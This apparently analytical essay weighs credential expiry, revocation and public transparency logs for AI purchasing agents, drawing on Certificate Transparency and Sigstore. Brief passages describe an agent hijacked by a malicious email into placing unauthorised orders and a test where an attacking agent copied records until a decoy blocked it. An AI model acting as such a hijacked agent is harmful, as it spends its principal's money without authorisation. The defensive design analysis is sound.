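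In a larger test of 60 sessions, the attacking agent copied the records in all 20 sessions without protection. Removing the underlying weakness reduced this to zero, so adding the decoy could not reduce it further, but the decoy did identify and block the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. Ghifiardi worked alone, with two small models and one mock service. In the trial with the three blocked agents, some of the attackers also failed for other reasons, such as requesting an address that didn't exist.

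### When revocation beats expiry

Suppose a thief copies one of the purchasing agent's access tokens just after the issuer signs it, but cannot renew it. With expiry alone, the thief has the token's full lifetime, *L*, whether or not anyone notices. With revocation, the thief has *M* + *D*, where *M* is the time it takes to notice the theft and *D* is the time it takes for the revocation to reach every server. Revocation is therefore faster if

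*M* + *D* < *L*

If the furniture maker notices the theft after ten minutes and the revocation message takes another minute, the thief has access for 11 minutes. That is much less than the lifetime of a one-hour token, but more than that of a five-minute token.

This assumes that somebody notices and the message works. Let *q* be the share of thefts for which one of these fails, and *T* the lifetime of the long token. The thief's average time is then

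(1 − *q*) × (*M* + *D*) + *q* × *T*

With Microsoft's maximum of 28 hours, *T* is 1,680 minutes. The table gives the average number of minutes a thief would have:

| Thefts missed (*q*) | 5-minute token, no events | 1-hour token, no events | 28-hour token with events | 1-hour token with events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 60 | 11 | 11 |
| 1% | 5 | 60 | 28 | 11 |
| 3% | 5 | 60 | 61 | 12 |
| 10% | 5 | 60 | 178 | 16 |
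| All | 5 | 60 | 1,680 | 60 |

If the furniture maker misses more than about one theft in 34 (just under 3%), it would be better off with one-hour tokens and no events than with 28-hour tokens. A decoy that caught thieves within a minute would bring *M* + *D* down to two minutes. Even then, a 28-hour token would do worse than a five-minute one if detection or the message failed in more than about one theft in 560. Nobody has published a figure for *q* in real systems.

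The results in the last column are never worse than those in the two before it, because a stolen token works for an hour instead of a day if the theft goes unnoticed. Microsoft lengthened its tokens' lifetime for stability, but revocation events don't require long lifetimes. A company that cares more about theft could accept the events and keep the lifetime at an hour.

The comparison changes if someone has hijacked the agent, or stolen a refresh token as well. Expiry can't help until somebody notices, because the issuer keeps renewing the credentials. Suppose an attacker takes over the purchasing agent with a malicious email at 10:00 and the buyer withdraws the grant at 10:30. With five-minute tokens, the agent could keep going until 10:35, while a pushed event that takes a second would stop it at 10:30:01. In between, it could make up to 600 calls, any of which could be the order for €60,000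 of oak. If the event took Microsoft's full 15 minutes, the agent could continue until 10:45. If the event got lost and the agent held a 28-hour token issued at 10:25, it could go on ordering until 14:25 the next day.

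## What a public log shows that expiry cannot

Revocation requires someone to know which credential to withdraw. If an intruder obtains tokens that nobody at the furniture maker knows about, nobody will ask to revoke them, and expiry won't reveal them either.

Anyone who relies on expiry without a public log is assuming three things:

1. The harm stops when the credential does.
2. Issuers issue credentials only to the right parties.
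3. Nobody needs a record of the credential afterwards.

### Tasks that need no public log

All three premises hold well enough for some tasks. Suppose the furniture maker has an agent that reads the temperature in its varnish store from a sensor on the company's own network. Reading the sensor changes nothing, so no work continues after the token expires. An intruder with a wrongly issued token would learn only the temperature. Nobody will ask next year who took the reading. The premises also hold well enough for an agent that looks up public train times, or one that practises on a copy of the ordering system that the company wipes every night.

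The second premise is never certain, because an attacker can compromise any issuer. That uncertainty hardly matters for these tasks, since an attacker would gain little from a wrongly issued token.

Browser makers also exempt some credentials from public logging. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* explains that Chrome requires logging only for issuers that browsers or devices trust by default, so a company that runs its own issuer for internal websites is exempt. One reason to want such an exemption, according to Apple, is that a public entry would reveal that an internal server exists. A log of purchasing tokens could likewise show competitors which suppliers the furniture maker uses.

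The purchasing agent fails all three tests because it can set up a standing order that outlasts its token, an intruder could spend real money with a wrongly issued token, and the supplier may need to prove months later that an order was genuine.

### Finding what an expired token left behind

A log of issued tokens can narrow the search for anything still active, although it does not list the orders an agent placed with them. Suppose the furniture maker finds an entry for a token that nobody requested, issued at 03:10 for the supplier's delivery service. With a five-minute lifetime and two minutes of leeway, the token worked until 03:17. The furniture maker can ask the delivery service for everything created in those seven minutes, and might find a delivery key with no expiry date.

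Most of the useful information here comes from the delivery service's own records. If only the first premise failed, ordinary records of what agents had done would usually be more useful than a public log of their tokens.

### An issuer that signs for an intruder

The second premise matters more. Suppose an intruder gets control of the furniture maker's issuer and has it sign a new five-minute token every five minutes. Every token has a genuine signature, names the right supplier and expires on time, so the supplier accepts them all. If the first sign of trouble is an invoice 30 days later, the intruder will have used 8,640 tokens. Shortening the tokens to one minute would not have stopped the intruder, who would have used 43,200 instead.

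What a log would contain depends on how the intruder gets the tokens:

| The intruder's method | What appears in the log | How the furniture maker could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Registers a second agent with the issuer | Tokens for an unknown agent | By checking the names |
| Requests tokens in the real agent's name | More tokens than the real agent received | By comparing the entries with the agent's own list |
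| Steals the issuer's signing key and signs tokens elsewhere | Nothing, if the intruder doesn't submit them | Only if the supplier refuses unlogged tokens |

The last row shows why logging needs the relying party's help. If the supplier requires proof that each token is in the log, a thief with the signing key must either log the token, which leaves public evidence, or have it refused. The log also needs an operator other than the issuer, because otherwise one break-in could give an intruder control of both.

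Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has rules of this kind. Its issuer, Fulcio, must publish every certificate to a log, and Sigstore's *Security Model* forbids client software to trust a certificate that is missing from the log. Ordinary login tokens have no equivalent. Sigstore's blog notes that the identity providers that confirm users' identities to Fulcio do not publish the tokens they issue.

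Finding the entries does not end the intrusion. If the issuer was only tricked, it can remove the false agent and refuse to renew its credential. If the intruder controls the issuer, the issuer can't be relied on to do this, so the supplier has to stop accepting its signatures until the furniture maker has replaced the signing key.

### How Certificate Transparency began

Website owners had this problem first. Browsers trust many issuers, and in general any of them can sign a certificate for any domain. In 2011 an intruder got the Dutch issuer DigiNotar to sign certificates for Google's domains, among others, and someone used one to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google had no public list of DigiNotar's certificates that it could check for its own domains.

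Certificate Transparency provides such a list. As Chromium points out, it also lets browser makers and the public check whether an issuer follows its stated practices.

Google introduced the requirement in stages, starting with Extended Validation certificates, for which issuers check the identity of the organisation behind a website. It then imposed logging on the issuer Symantec as a punishment, according to Hardenize's *Certificate transparency compliance monitoring*. Finally, from 24 July 2018, Chrome required logging for all public certificates issued after 30 April that year, according to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, an archived US government notice to federal agencies.

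A certificate usually gets its proof of logging in four steps:

1. The issuer prepares a precertificate, which is a near-copy of the certificate that browsers will not accept, and sends it to two or more logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, or SCT. This is the operator's signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time.
3. The issuer puts the SCTs into the final certificate and signs it.
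4. When a visitor opens the website, the browser checks the SCTs against its list of approved logs.

### What browsers require today

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* bases the number of SCTs a certificate needs on its lifetime, and requires at least two to come from different log operators. Apple's rules, which Wilson (2021) announced in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*, use the same numbers. Wilson explained that letting all of a certificate's SCTs come from one operator was risky. Firefox followed much later, with desktop version 135, and requires "essentially, 2 SCTs", according to Mozilla's *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms starting with version 135*. Firefox for Android has had the requirement since version 145, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*.

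| Browser | Lifetime of 180 days or less | Longer lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2 SCTs | 3 SCTs |
| Safari | 2 SCTs | 3 SCTs |
| Firefox | About 2 SCTs | About 2 SCTs |

(The numbers are for SCTs inside the certificate, which is the usual place for them.)

For years these rules applied only to what browsers accepted, so issuers could still sign unlogged certificates. Chrome would reject such a certificate but did not treat signing it as a violation. Other software might accept it, and nobody reading the logs would know it existed.

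Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) closed most of that gap. Since 15 June 2026, issuers that Chrome trusts have had to log every precertificate for a website before they issue the certificate. DigiCert's *Logging public TLS SSL certificates in to public CT logs* says customers can no longer opt out of logging, and that the company has logged even its test certificates since 1 June.

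An intruder with an issuer's signing key will not follow that policy, so visitors still depend on their browser's check. Google publishes a new list of approved logs every day, and Chrome stops checking that certificates are logged if it has gone 70 days without an update. This keeps an old browser from rejecting certificates recorded in newer logs that it doesn't recognise, but it also means the browser might accept an unlogged certificate.

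### The first six-day certificate

None of these policies exempts short-lived certificates. Chrome's and Apple's lower category is "180 days or less", with no minimum, so a 160-hour or one-day certificate needs the same two SCTs as one that lasts 180 days. *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available* (Ristić, 2026) reports that customers can get one-day certificates from Google Trust Services. Google Chrome's root policy encourages issuers to use short-lived certificates when they demonstrate their automation, but doesn't exempt those certificates from logging.

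Let's Encrypt issued its first six-day certificate to itself on 19 February 2025. Let's Encrypt's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* links to the public log entry and prints the certificate, which contains SCTs from two logs, signed less than a tenth of a second apart. The announcement also said that six-day certificates would carry no addresses at which a browser could check for revocation. (The first one still had an OCSP address in it, and Let's Encrypt revoked it straight away to observe its whole life cycle.)

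Expiry has replaced revocation for the Web's shortest-lived certificates, though public logging continues. That makes sense because expiry limits how long a stolen key is useful but does not correct an issuer's mistake. If an issuer gives a certificate to the wrong person, it can make the same mistake again before the first certificate expires, and the domain's owner needs some way of finding out.

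### Checking a signature after its certificate has expired

Signed software is the clearest case where someone needs a record afterwards. Users install a package months or years after its developer signed it, and want to know that the signature was valid when it was made. Developers traditionally kept a signing key for years, which gave thieves years to steal it. Sigstore's certificates typically last about ten minutes, according to the consultancy Improving, so almost all of them have expired by the time a user checks them.

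Suppose a developer releases a package at 14:04 on 3 March:

1. She logs in with an identity provider, which gives her signing tool a token with her email address.
2. The tool creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio.
3. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that links her address to the key from 14:00 to 14:10, and logs the certificate.
4. The tool signs the package with the private key.
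5. A timestamp authority, a service that certifies when it received something, signs a statement that the signature existed at 14:04.
6. The tool sends a record of the signature to Rekor, Sigstore's second public log, and receives an inclusion proof.
7. The developer publishes the package with the certificate, the signature, the timestamp and the proof.

When a user installs the package a year later, their software checks that 14:04 fell within the certificate's ten minutes, that the certificate names the expected developer, and that the signature matches the package. It also checks the inclusion proof, but not whether the certificate is still valid.

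The time must come from someone other than the developer. Otherwise, a thief who found her private key in April could sign a malicious package and date it 3 March. A timestamp authority would instead date the thief's signature April, so the user's software would reject it. For the same reason, Sigstore's *Timestamps* recommends that the authority sign over the signature and not just the package. A timestamp on the package would show only that the package existed in March, not that anybody had signed it then.

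The first version of Rekor usually supplied timestamps from its internal clock. They were not part of the Merkle tree, so the operator could change them without detection. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledged that timestamps would be easier to forge over short periods, and relied on saved copies of the log's signed statements as evidence if its clock later changed.

Rekor's second version no longer provides timestamps. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says that signing tools will get them from a separate service, and that the first version will keep running for now. If the third premise fails, that doesn't prove a public log is needed, because a timestamp authority can give a later verifier the trustworthy evidence of the time it needs without publishing anything.

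Rekor's remaining purpose is to let people see signatures made in their names. Fulcio accepts a valid login token as sufficient proof of identity, so an attacker who takes over a developer's account can get a valid certificate and timestamp. *Security model*, from PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, explains that developers no longer have to guard a long-lived key, but users have to trust Fulcio, and that outsiders can use the certificate log to check whether Fulcio deserves that trust.

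### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that somebody with a compromised identity can sign and log a malicious release like any other, so a log entry is not a sign of approval. The entry helps only if the identity's owner sees it and acts.

Even experienced companies can miss log entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the issuer Fina CA signed 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up domain names, without Cloudflare's authorisation. Cloudflare learned about them from outsiders and found no evidence of misuse, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

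Cloudflare had monitoring. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* reports that the company managed too many names and certificates to review the log entries by hand, and that its automatic alerts were so noisy that it had not turned them on for all its domains. Fina told iTnews that the certificates came from internal tests of its issuing process.

If each certificate had lasted only six days, most would have expired long before anyone complained. Visitors would have been safer, but Fina's mistake would have gone on just as long. The log preserved evidence of the mistake, which expiry could not have done, but nobody read that evidence for 18 months.

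Sigstore has the same difficulty. Purdue University checks that entries are only ever added to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*. This check would catch an operator who removed an entry, but not a thief who added one in a developer's name. Only the developer, or a program acting for her, can tell whether an entry matches a release she made. Sigstore's *Threat Model* therefore tells users to monitor their own identities as well as the log's consistency.

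With funding from the Open Source Security Foundation, Trail of Bits has been preparing rekor-monitor, a program that can notify maintainers when somebody signs a release in their project's name. Such an alert might have helped TanStack, whose maintainers heard about the malicious packages from an outside researcher half an hour after the first batch. But it would have arrived after publication, and only if the attacker's releases had gone through Sigstore.

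### Log delays and five-minute tokens

A monitor can't find an entry until the log publishes it. An SCT is only a promise to publish, so a browser may accept a certificate while its entry is still waiting. The longest permitted wait is the maximum merge delay. Apple allows 24 hours for logs of the older design and one minute for logs of a newer design, which publish their trees as ordinary files. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* sets the same limit for the newer logs. Rekor's second version takes a few seconds to add an entry and returns an inclusion proof instead of a promise.

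| Type of log | Wait before an entry appears | Time left on a five-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Older Certificate Transparency log | Up to 24 hours | Possibly none |
| Newer Certificate Transparency log | Up to 1 minute | At least 4 minutes |
| Rekor, second version | A few seconds | Almost 5 minutes |

These limits apply to logs for website certificates and software signatures. Nobody runs such a log for purchasing tokens, but the limits show what one would have to achieve. A 24-hour wait is reasonable for a 47-day certificate, but an intruder could use 288 five-minute tokens in that time.

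The monitor's schedule matters just as much. Suppose an intruder has tricked an honest issuer into serving a false agent. Let *P* be the log's publication delay, *C* the time between the monitor's readings, *A* the time the furniture maker takes to have renewals stopped, and *L* the token's lifetime. If the monitor recognises the first false entry it reads, and the supplier allows no clock leeway, the intruder has access for at most

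*P* + *C* + *A* + *L*

With ten minutes to act and five-minute tokens, that gives:

| Log and monitor | Longest access |
|---|---|
| 24-hour log, read once a day | 48 hours 15 minutes |
| One-minute log, read once a day | 24 hours 16 minutes |
| One-minute log, read every minute | 17 minutes |
| No log, discovery from an invoice after 30 days | 30 days 15 minutes |

Even in the third row, the first token expires before anyone acts. The log helps by allowing someone to stop the renewals that would have followed, but most of that benefit is lost if the reader is slow, even when the log is fast. Stopping the first token before it expires would take an automatic response. If the alarm came after two minutes and a revocation message reached the supplier at once, the token would lose its last three minutes, or 360 calls at the purchasing agent's speed. The €60,000 oak order could still have gone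 through in the first two minutes.

The issuer should also log a token before handing it over, as Chrome now requires for certificates. Chrome lets logs reject expired certificates, and a token log with the same rule might never record a token that the issuer submitted six minutes late, because the token could already have expired.

But logging first makes every renewal depend on the log. Apple requires its approved logs to be available 99% of the time, which permits an average of 14 minutes of downtime a day. Such downtime would not affect a website that renews its certificate weeks early. The purchasing agent has at most five minutes to renew, so its issuer would need a spare log.

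### Settling a dispute about an order

Suppose the supplier claims in March that the purchasing agent ordered oak at 10:04 on 12 January, and the furniture maker denies it. The token expired at 10:05 that day. If the supplier kept the token and its inclusion proof, it can show that the issuer signed a token that covered the time of the order.

A private record at the issuer could show the same thing if both sides trusted the issuer. A public log helps when they don't. A dishonest issuer could sign a token in March and date it January, but could not insert it unnoticed among the log's January entries, because anyone who had kept a signed tree head from the end of January could show that the token was not in the log then.

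The token alone does not show who used it or what they ordered. With DPoP, the supplier would also have a statement signed with the agent's key, but that statement covers the type of request and the web address, not the contents of the order. To prove that the agent asked for oak rather than screws, the supplier would need the agent's signature on the order, and a trusted timestamp to show the signature dated from 12 January. Even these would not show whether a malicious email had misled the agent.

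## How short lifetimes multiply log entries

The furniture maker decides once that the purchasing agent may buy, but the issuer signs a new token every five minutes. A public log of tokens would grow with every renewal, even when nobody had made a new decision. Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen token, but they also add work for whoever stores or reads the log.

### Counting the entries

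Suppose each agent holds one credential at a time and the issuer logs each credential once. The number of entries is then

*E* = *A* × *T* / *I*

where *A* is the number of active agents, *T* is the length of the period and *I* is the time between renewals. One purchasing agent with five-minute tokens makes 288 entries a day and 25,920 over the 90 days of its grant, all for a single decision. A million such agents make 288 million entries a day, or about 3,300 a second.

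The formula also applies to website certificates. Cutting their lifetime from 398 days to 47 multiplies the number issued by about 8.5, and cutting it from 90 days to 160 hours multiplies the number by 13.5.

These figures assume that everyone renews at the last moment. Software usually renews earlier, which shortens *I* and adds entries:

| When the agent renews a five-minute token | Entries a day, one agent | Entries a day, a million agents |
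|---|---|---|
| At expiry | 288 | 288 million |
| Two thirds of the way through, as many websites do | 432 | 432 million |
| Halfway through, as SPIRE does with certificates | 576 | 576 million |

The factor of 8.5 holds if a website renews at the same fraction of each certificate's lifetime before and after the change. But automation often changes that fraction. A site owner who replaced 398-day certificates by hand a month before they expired did so every 368 days. Software that replaces 47-day certificates after two thirds of their lifetime does so every 31 days, almost 12 times as often.

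Browser rules partly offset the increase in log entries, because Chrome and Safari require three SCTs for a 398-day certificate but only two for a 47-day one. An issuer that submits each certificate to the minimum number of logs would therefore make about 5.6 times as many entries after the cut to 47 days, rather than 8.5 times as many.

### What website logs hold and cost

Log operators divide their logs into sections called shards, which often cover six months each. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who designed the newer kind of website log, reports in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* that the largest six-month shard so far has 1.93 billion entries. That averages about 10.5 million entries a day. About 36,000 purchasing agents would match this pace, and a million would produce 1.93 billion entries in less than a week.

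Published costs differ enormously. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, put the annual cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's older logs at close to seven figures. Valsorda's company, Geomys, runs a log called Tuscolo for about $10,000 a year, including hardware and bandwidth:

| | Let's Encrypt's older logs | Geomys's Tuscolo log |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | Almost $1 million | About $10,000 |
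| Storage | 7–10 TB per six-month shard | 314 GiB in June 2026, after compression |
| Where the entries are | A relational database | Ordinary files on one server |

Tuscolo holds much less data, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but the way a log stores its entries explains a good part of the difference.

In the older design, a log server computed the proof for an entry from its database each time someone requested it. Each certificate needed a different proof, so caching proofs helped little. The databases also became hard to manage, and one of Let's Encrypt's test logs failed when it reached a 16 TiB limit in its database software.

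The newer design cuts the tree into files called tiles. A tile holds 256 entries, or 256 hashes from one level of the tree. The 256 hashes in a full tile combine into a single hash in a tile further up. Four levels of tiles can cover 4.3 billion entries, more than twice as many as the largest shard has.

A full tile never changes and is the same for every reader, so the operator can keep it in cheap file storage, compress it if it holds entries, and let other companies' servers keep copies close to readers. Readers download the tiles they need and work out the proofs themselves. Valsorda estimates that this cuts a log's bandwidth use by almost 80%, although easier access may attract more readers.

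Let's Encrypt, which issues most public certificates, tested the design for a year with three logs that recorded every certificate it issued. One server per log handled all the writing comfortably, according to Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025). Storage and outgoing bandwidth are the largest demands on an operator. Let's Encrypt expected its production logs to cost more than Valsorda's but far less than its old ones, which it has since closed.

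MerkleMap, a company that monitors logs, disputes the cost of the old design. Its *Static Certificate Transparency* multiplies Let's Encrypt's figure of up to 20 TB a year by Amazon's database storage price to get $27,600. MerkleMap believes the total, including large servers and spare copies, should not exceed $200,000. The storage calculation is correct, but Aas attributes much of the expense to the fast disks and memory a database needs when many people read it at once. MerkleMap also has an interest in the old design, because the new one requires monitors to rewrite their software. Even by MerkleMap's estimate, the old design on Amazon's cloud could cost many times as much as Tuscolo.

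### Deleting old entries

An operator can close a whole shard of an append-only log, though it can't remove single entries. Each shard accepts only certificates that expire within a set date range. Let's Encrypt splits its current production logs, Sycamore and Willow, this way, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. Once that range has passed, every certificate in the shard has expired, and the operator can make the shard read-only and later delete it. McPherrin announced this for the 2025 shards in January 2026, in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*.

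Deletion makes a large difference to how much short lifetimes cost. Suppose that a site renews each certificate when it expires, after a lifetime of *L*, and that the log deletes each entry a fixed time *R* after expiry. The log then holds on average

1 + *R* / *L*

entries for each site. The 1 is the current certificate, and *R* / *L* is the number of expired ones that the log hasn't yet deleted. With deletion 30 days after expiry, the figures are:

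| Lifetime | Entries written in a year | Entries held at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 47 days | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 160 hours | 55 | 5.5 |
| 5 minutes | 105,120 | 8,641 |

When lifetimes fall from 398 days to 47, logs receive 8.5 times as many entries but hold only about 1.5 times as many. Valsorda likewise expects shorter lifetimes to speed up issuance but also to make replacing shards more efficient.

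In practice, the savings are smaller because a shard has to be closed all at once. If a shard covers six months, an entry that expires on the shard's first day stays for about seven months, including the extra 30 days. A log of five-minute tokens could use one-day shards, since almost every token would expire on the day the issuer signed it. But even if each shard closed as soon as the 30 days were over, almost all the tokens in the log would be expired.

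Deleting a log can also cause alarm. Geomys took offline a Tuscolo shard covering the second half of 2025, and Andrew Ayer, who follows such logs closely, replied that restoring it would help stop monitors from raising alarms. Geomys restored public access in January 2026 (Ayer and Valsorda, 2026, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*). Ayer wanted browsers to mark a log as retired by the day it closes. Otherwise, a monitor can't easily tell a planned closure from an operator's attempt to hide something.

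### Who stores the log and who reads it

A log of tokens could use much smaller entries than a log of website certificates. *Merkle Tree Agent Certificates (MTAC)* (Burls, 2026), which proposes a credential format for AI agents, gives an example entry of 138 bytes. The entry contains the agent's name, its sponsor, one permission and two dates. The log also needs a 32-byte hash for each entry, which brings the total to 170 bytes, plus a little for the upper levels of the tree.

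At that size, a million purchasing agents would add about 49 GB a day. If the log kept entries for 30 days after expiry, it would hold about 1.5 TB, within the 1–3 TB that Valsorda advises new operators of website logs to plan for. Keeping them for six months instead would raise the total to about 9 TB.

Storage alone therefore doesn't rule out logging every token, even for a million agents. Writing entries fast enough may be harder, since the log would receive about 27 times as many per second as the largest website shard does on average. Nobody has published a test of a tiled log at that rate with five-minute tokens, whose renewals can't be delayed long by a slow log.

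The furniture maker wants to see the 288 entries a day that its own agent should produce, and any others in its name. To be sure of finding them, its monitor has to read all 288 million daily entries. This takes a steady connection of about 4.5 megabits a second, which an office can easily manage.

But other companies would want to check their agents too. If 100,000 companies each read the whole log, together they would download about 450 gigabits a second. Tuscolo served between 0.4 and 0.8 gigabits a second in June 2026. Tiles make it easier to spread such traffic over many servers, but serving it still costs money.

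Let's Encrypt's older logs sometimes became overloaded when clients tried to download everything. Limiting each client's speed protected the databases but made reading the logs slow, which Aas regards as a serious weakness in a system that should detect wrongly issued certificates quickly.

Most companies would therefore rely on a monitoring service that reads the log once for many customers. The furniture maker would then have to trust the service not to miss or hide an entry. Valsorda hopes that "verifiable indexes", one of several ideas for reducing the burden, will mean fewer parties need to read whole logs.

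Website monitors also read many entries more than once. An issuer submits each certificate to at least two logs, and people copy certificates from one log to others. A monitor can't assume that any two logs have the same contents, so it has to download every log.

### How Merkle Tree Certificates work

A proposed new kind of website certificate would reduce both kinds of cost. Today an issuer signs a certificate and has logs record it. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, reverse the order, so that an issuer certifies something by adding it to a log of its own:

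1. **Request.** A website asks for a certificate, and the issuer checks that the site controls the domain.
2. **Entry.** The issuer adds an entry with the domain name, the dates and a hash of the site's public key. The entry contains no signature.
3. **Signature.** After adding a group of entries, the issuer signs a checkpoint, which commits it to everything in the log so far. It also signs one or two subtrees, smaller trees that cover the new entries.
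4. **Cosignatures.** Other organisations check that the log has only grown, and add their own signatures. Some also keep a full copy, called a mirror.
5. **Certificate.** The issuer gives the site a certificate with the full public key, an inclusion proof for a subtree, and the signatures on that subtree.
6. **Visit.** A browser hashes the public key, rebuilds the entry and uses the proof to calculate the subtree's hash. It then checks that the issuer and enough trusted cosigners have signed that hash.

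Suppose 1,000 websites request certificates before the next checkpoint. Today they need at least 3,000 signatures, because each certificate needs one from the issuer and two from logs. With the new design and two cosigners, nine signatures are enough, because the issuer and both cosigners each sign one checkpoint and at most two subtrees. All 1,000 sites share those signatures, and each site needs a proof of roughly ten hashes to show that the signatures cover its entry.

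The hash in the entry is enough to identify the public key, so a domain owner can hash its own keys and compare the results with the log. An unfamiliar hash in an entry for its domain may mean that somebody else holds a working certificate.

The savings matter most for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers but uses much larger keys and signatures. ML-DSA-44, one of the new signature methods, needs 1,312 bytes for a key and 2,420 for a signature, compared with as little as 32 and 64 today. The table shows what this means for a shard the size of the largest so far. It counts only keys, key hashes and signatures:

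| Design | Bytes per entry | Total | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current logs, smallest current keys and signatures | 96 | 185 GB | 1.93 billion |
| Current logs, ML-DSA-44 | 3,732 | 7.2 TB | 1.93 billion |
| Merkle Tree Certificates, with a 32-byte hash | 32 | 62 GB | 1.93 billion |

The third row uses more than 99% fewer bytes than the second but has the same number of entries. Halving credential lifetimes still doubles the number of entries the issuer has to add, and monitors still have to look at each one.

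Monitors would at least download each entry only once, because every entry is in exactly one issuer's log and the mirrors can prove that their copies match. Benjamin (2025) explained to log operators in *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* that someone who has downloaded entries 1,000 to 2,000 from one mirror doesn't need to fetch them from another.

The issuer can also stop serving old entries without closing the log. In an example from the May 2026 version, Benjamin and colleagues take a log with entries 0 to 12 and remove everything before entry 7. The log keeps one hash for entries 0–3, another for entries 4 and 5, and the hash of entry 6. These three hashes replace the seven removed entries, and the issuer can still use them to prove that the remaining entries belong to the same tree.

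Browser makers would decide how long an entry must remain available. Benjamin and colleagues recommend a fixed period after expiry, giving six months as an example. With that period, a monitor has six months after expiry to check an entry, and a new monitor may see only six months of a domain's history. A log can remove an entry only once that entry and every earlier one have been expired for the full period. One 47-day certificate could therefore delay the removal of thousands of five-minute tokens added just after it, so an issuer that offers both should put them in separate logs.

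Another part of the design would rarely help five-minute tokens. Post-quantum signatures are large, and a site with a Merkle Tree Certificate that uses them has to send several to each visitor. To avoid this, the issuer marks a checkpoint as a "landmark" every hour or so, and browsers download the landmarks' hashes in the background. The site can then send a second version of its certificate, with an inclusion proof and no signatures. This works well for a 47-day certificate, but a five-minute token would usually expire before the next landmark.

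Benjamin and colleagues recommend renewing a certificate about three quarters of the way through its lifetime, so that browsers have time to download the new landmarks. This adds a third to the number of log entries, compared with renewing at expiry.

The proposal is still changing. IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*, the working group's document list, lists version 08, dated 1 November 2026, as a working-group document, not a finished standard. The charter in IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants) Internet Drafts* requires two implementations that work with each other before the group submits anything for publication. It also limits the group to ways of certifying public keys for names, so a log of what AI agents are allowed to do would need separate work.

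### Logging every agent token

The most direct design for agents copies Certificate Transparency and logs every token. Burls lists two drafts by others that would log events in the life of an agent's credential in this way. The furniture maker could then spot an unapproved agent, or an agent that received 576 tokens in a day when it should have received 288.

Competitors could use the log to identify the furniture maker's suppliers and to tell from the renewal times when its agent was running, though the log would not show what the agent did with a token.

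Hashing the company names would give little protection, because a competitor could hash the names of likely companies and look for matches. Adding a secret random value to each name before hashing would prevent this. But an intruder who requested a token could choose a different random value, so the furniture maker would not recognise the entry made in its name.

### Publishing only batch roots

Burls's design avoids most of this exposure by publishing much less. The issuer collects requests for a set period, such as a minute, and puts the resulting credentials into a Merkle tree. It signs only the root, with a post-quantum signature. A witness with a separate key signs the same root. Each agent receives its own entry, an inclusion proof and the signed root, and the supplier can check all three without contacting the issuer.

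With one batch a minute, the issuer would publish 1,440 roots a day, however many agents it served. A million agents that renewed every five minutes would fill each batch with about 200,000 credentials. Each credential's inclusion proof would need 18 hashes, or 576 bytes, whereas a separate signature would take 3,309 bytes.

An outside monitor would see the root, the time and the number of credentials in the batch. It could notice a missing batch, because the witness also signs a record of the highest batch number so far. But Burls acknowledges that the design gives a monitor no way to list the entries. If an intruder obtained one false token among 200,000, the furniture maker would have no list to search for it. The design also doesn't stop an issuer from showing different trees to different people.

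The roots are more useful in a dispute over an old order, because the supplier could prove that its token was in a batch without revealing the other 199,999 tokens. The token's permissions would still need careful interpretation, because the requesting side declared them. Burls forbids relying parties from treating them as evidence that an agent stayed within its limits.

### Keeping a private audit log

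*Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) proposes recording far more, in an audit log rather than a public one. The log gets an entry whenever an issuer creates a credential, an agent delegates one, someone verifies or revokes one, or one expires. Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Each credential also carries a hash of the original human instruction, which would help an investigator check whether the buyer had asked for oak.

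ACAP tokens last an hour by default and a day at most. With the default, the purchasing agent would produce 24 entries a day for new tokens and 24 for expired ones. If the supplier verified the token on every call and reported each check, it would add 172,800 more. For a million agents, that comes to about 173 billion entries a day, so logging every check affects the size of the log much more than the token's lifetime does. However, the supplier can verify a token without contacting the issuer, so the log would miss any checks the supplier didn't report.

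Outsiders see none of this unless the log's operator shows it to them. Unlike a public log, a hash chain with only one copy also gives weak protection against its own operator, who could change an entry and recalculate the hashes from there on. The furniture maker would need to have kept an earlier hash to notice.

### Logging grants instead of tokens

The remaining option is to log the furniture maker's decisions but not the tokens. The log would record the original grant, any change in its permissions, each delegation to another agent, and the end of the grant. If the buyer renewed her approval every week, the purchasing agent's 90 days would produce 14 entries, compared with 25,920 if every token were logged. A million such agents, starting on different days, would produce about 156,000 entries a day.

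The number of entries would no longer depend on a token's lifetime. The issuer could cut that lifetime from five minutes to one without adding entries, and a log outage would delay new grants but not renewals. The supplier could require each token to include an identifier for its grant, then check that the grant was in the log. The supplier could also store the grant's inclusion proof for the whole 90 days.

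This would expose an intruder who registered a second agent, because that agent would need its own grant. It would miss an intruder who obtained extra tokens in the real agent's name, since those tokens would rely on a genuine grant. Someone who had stolen the issuer's signing key could create such tokens without contacting the issuer.

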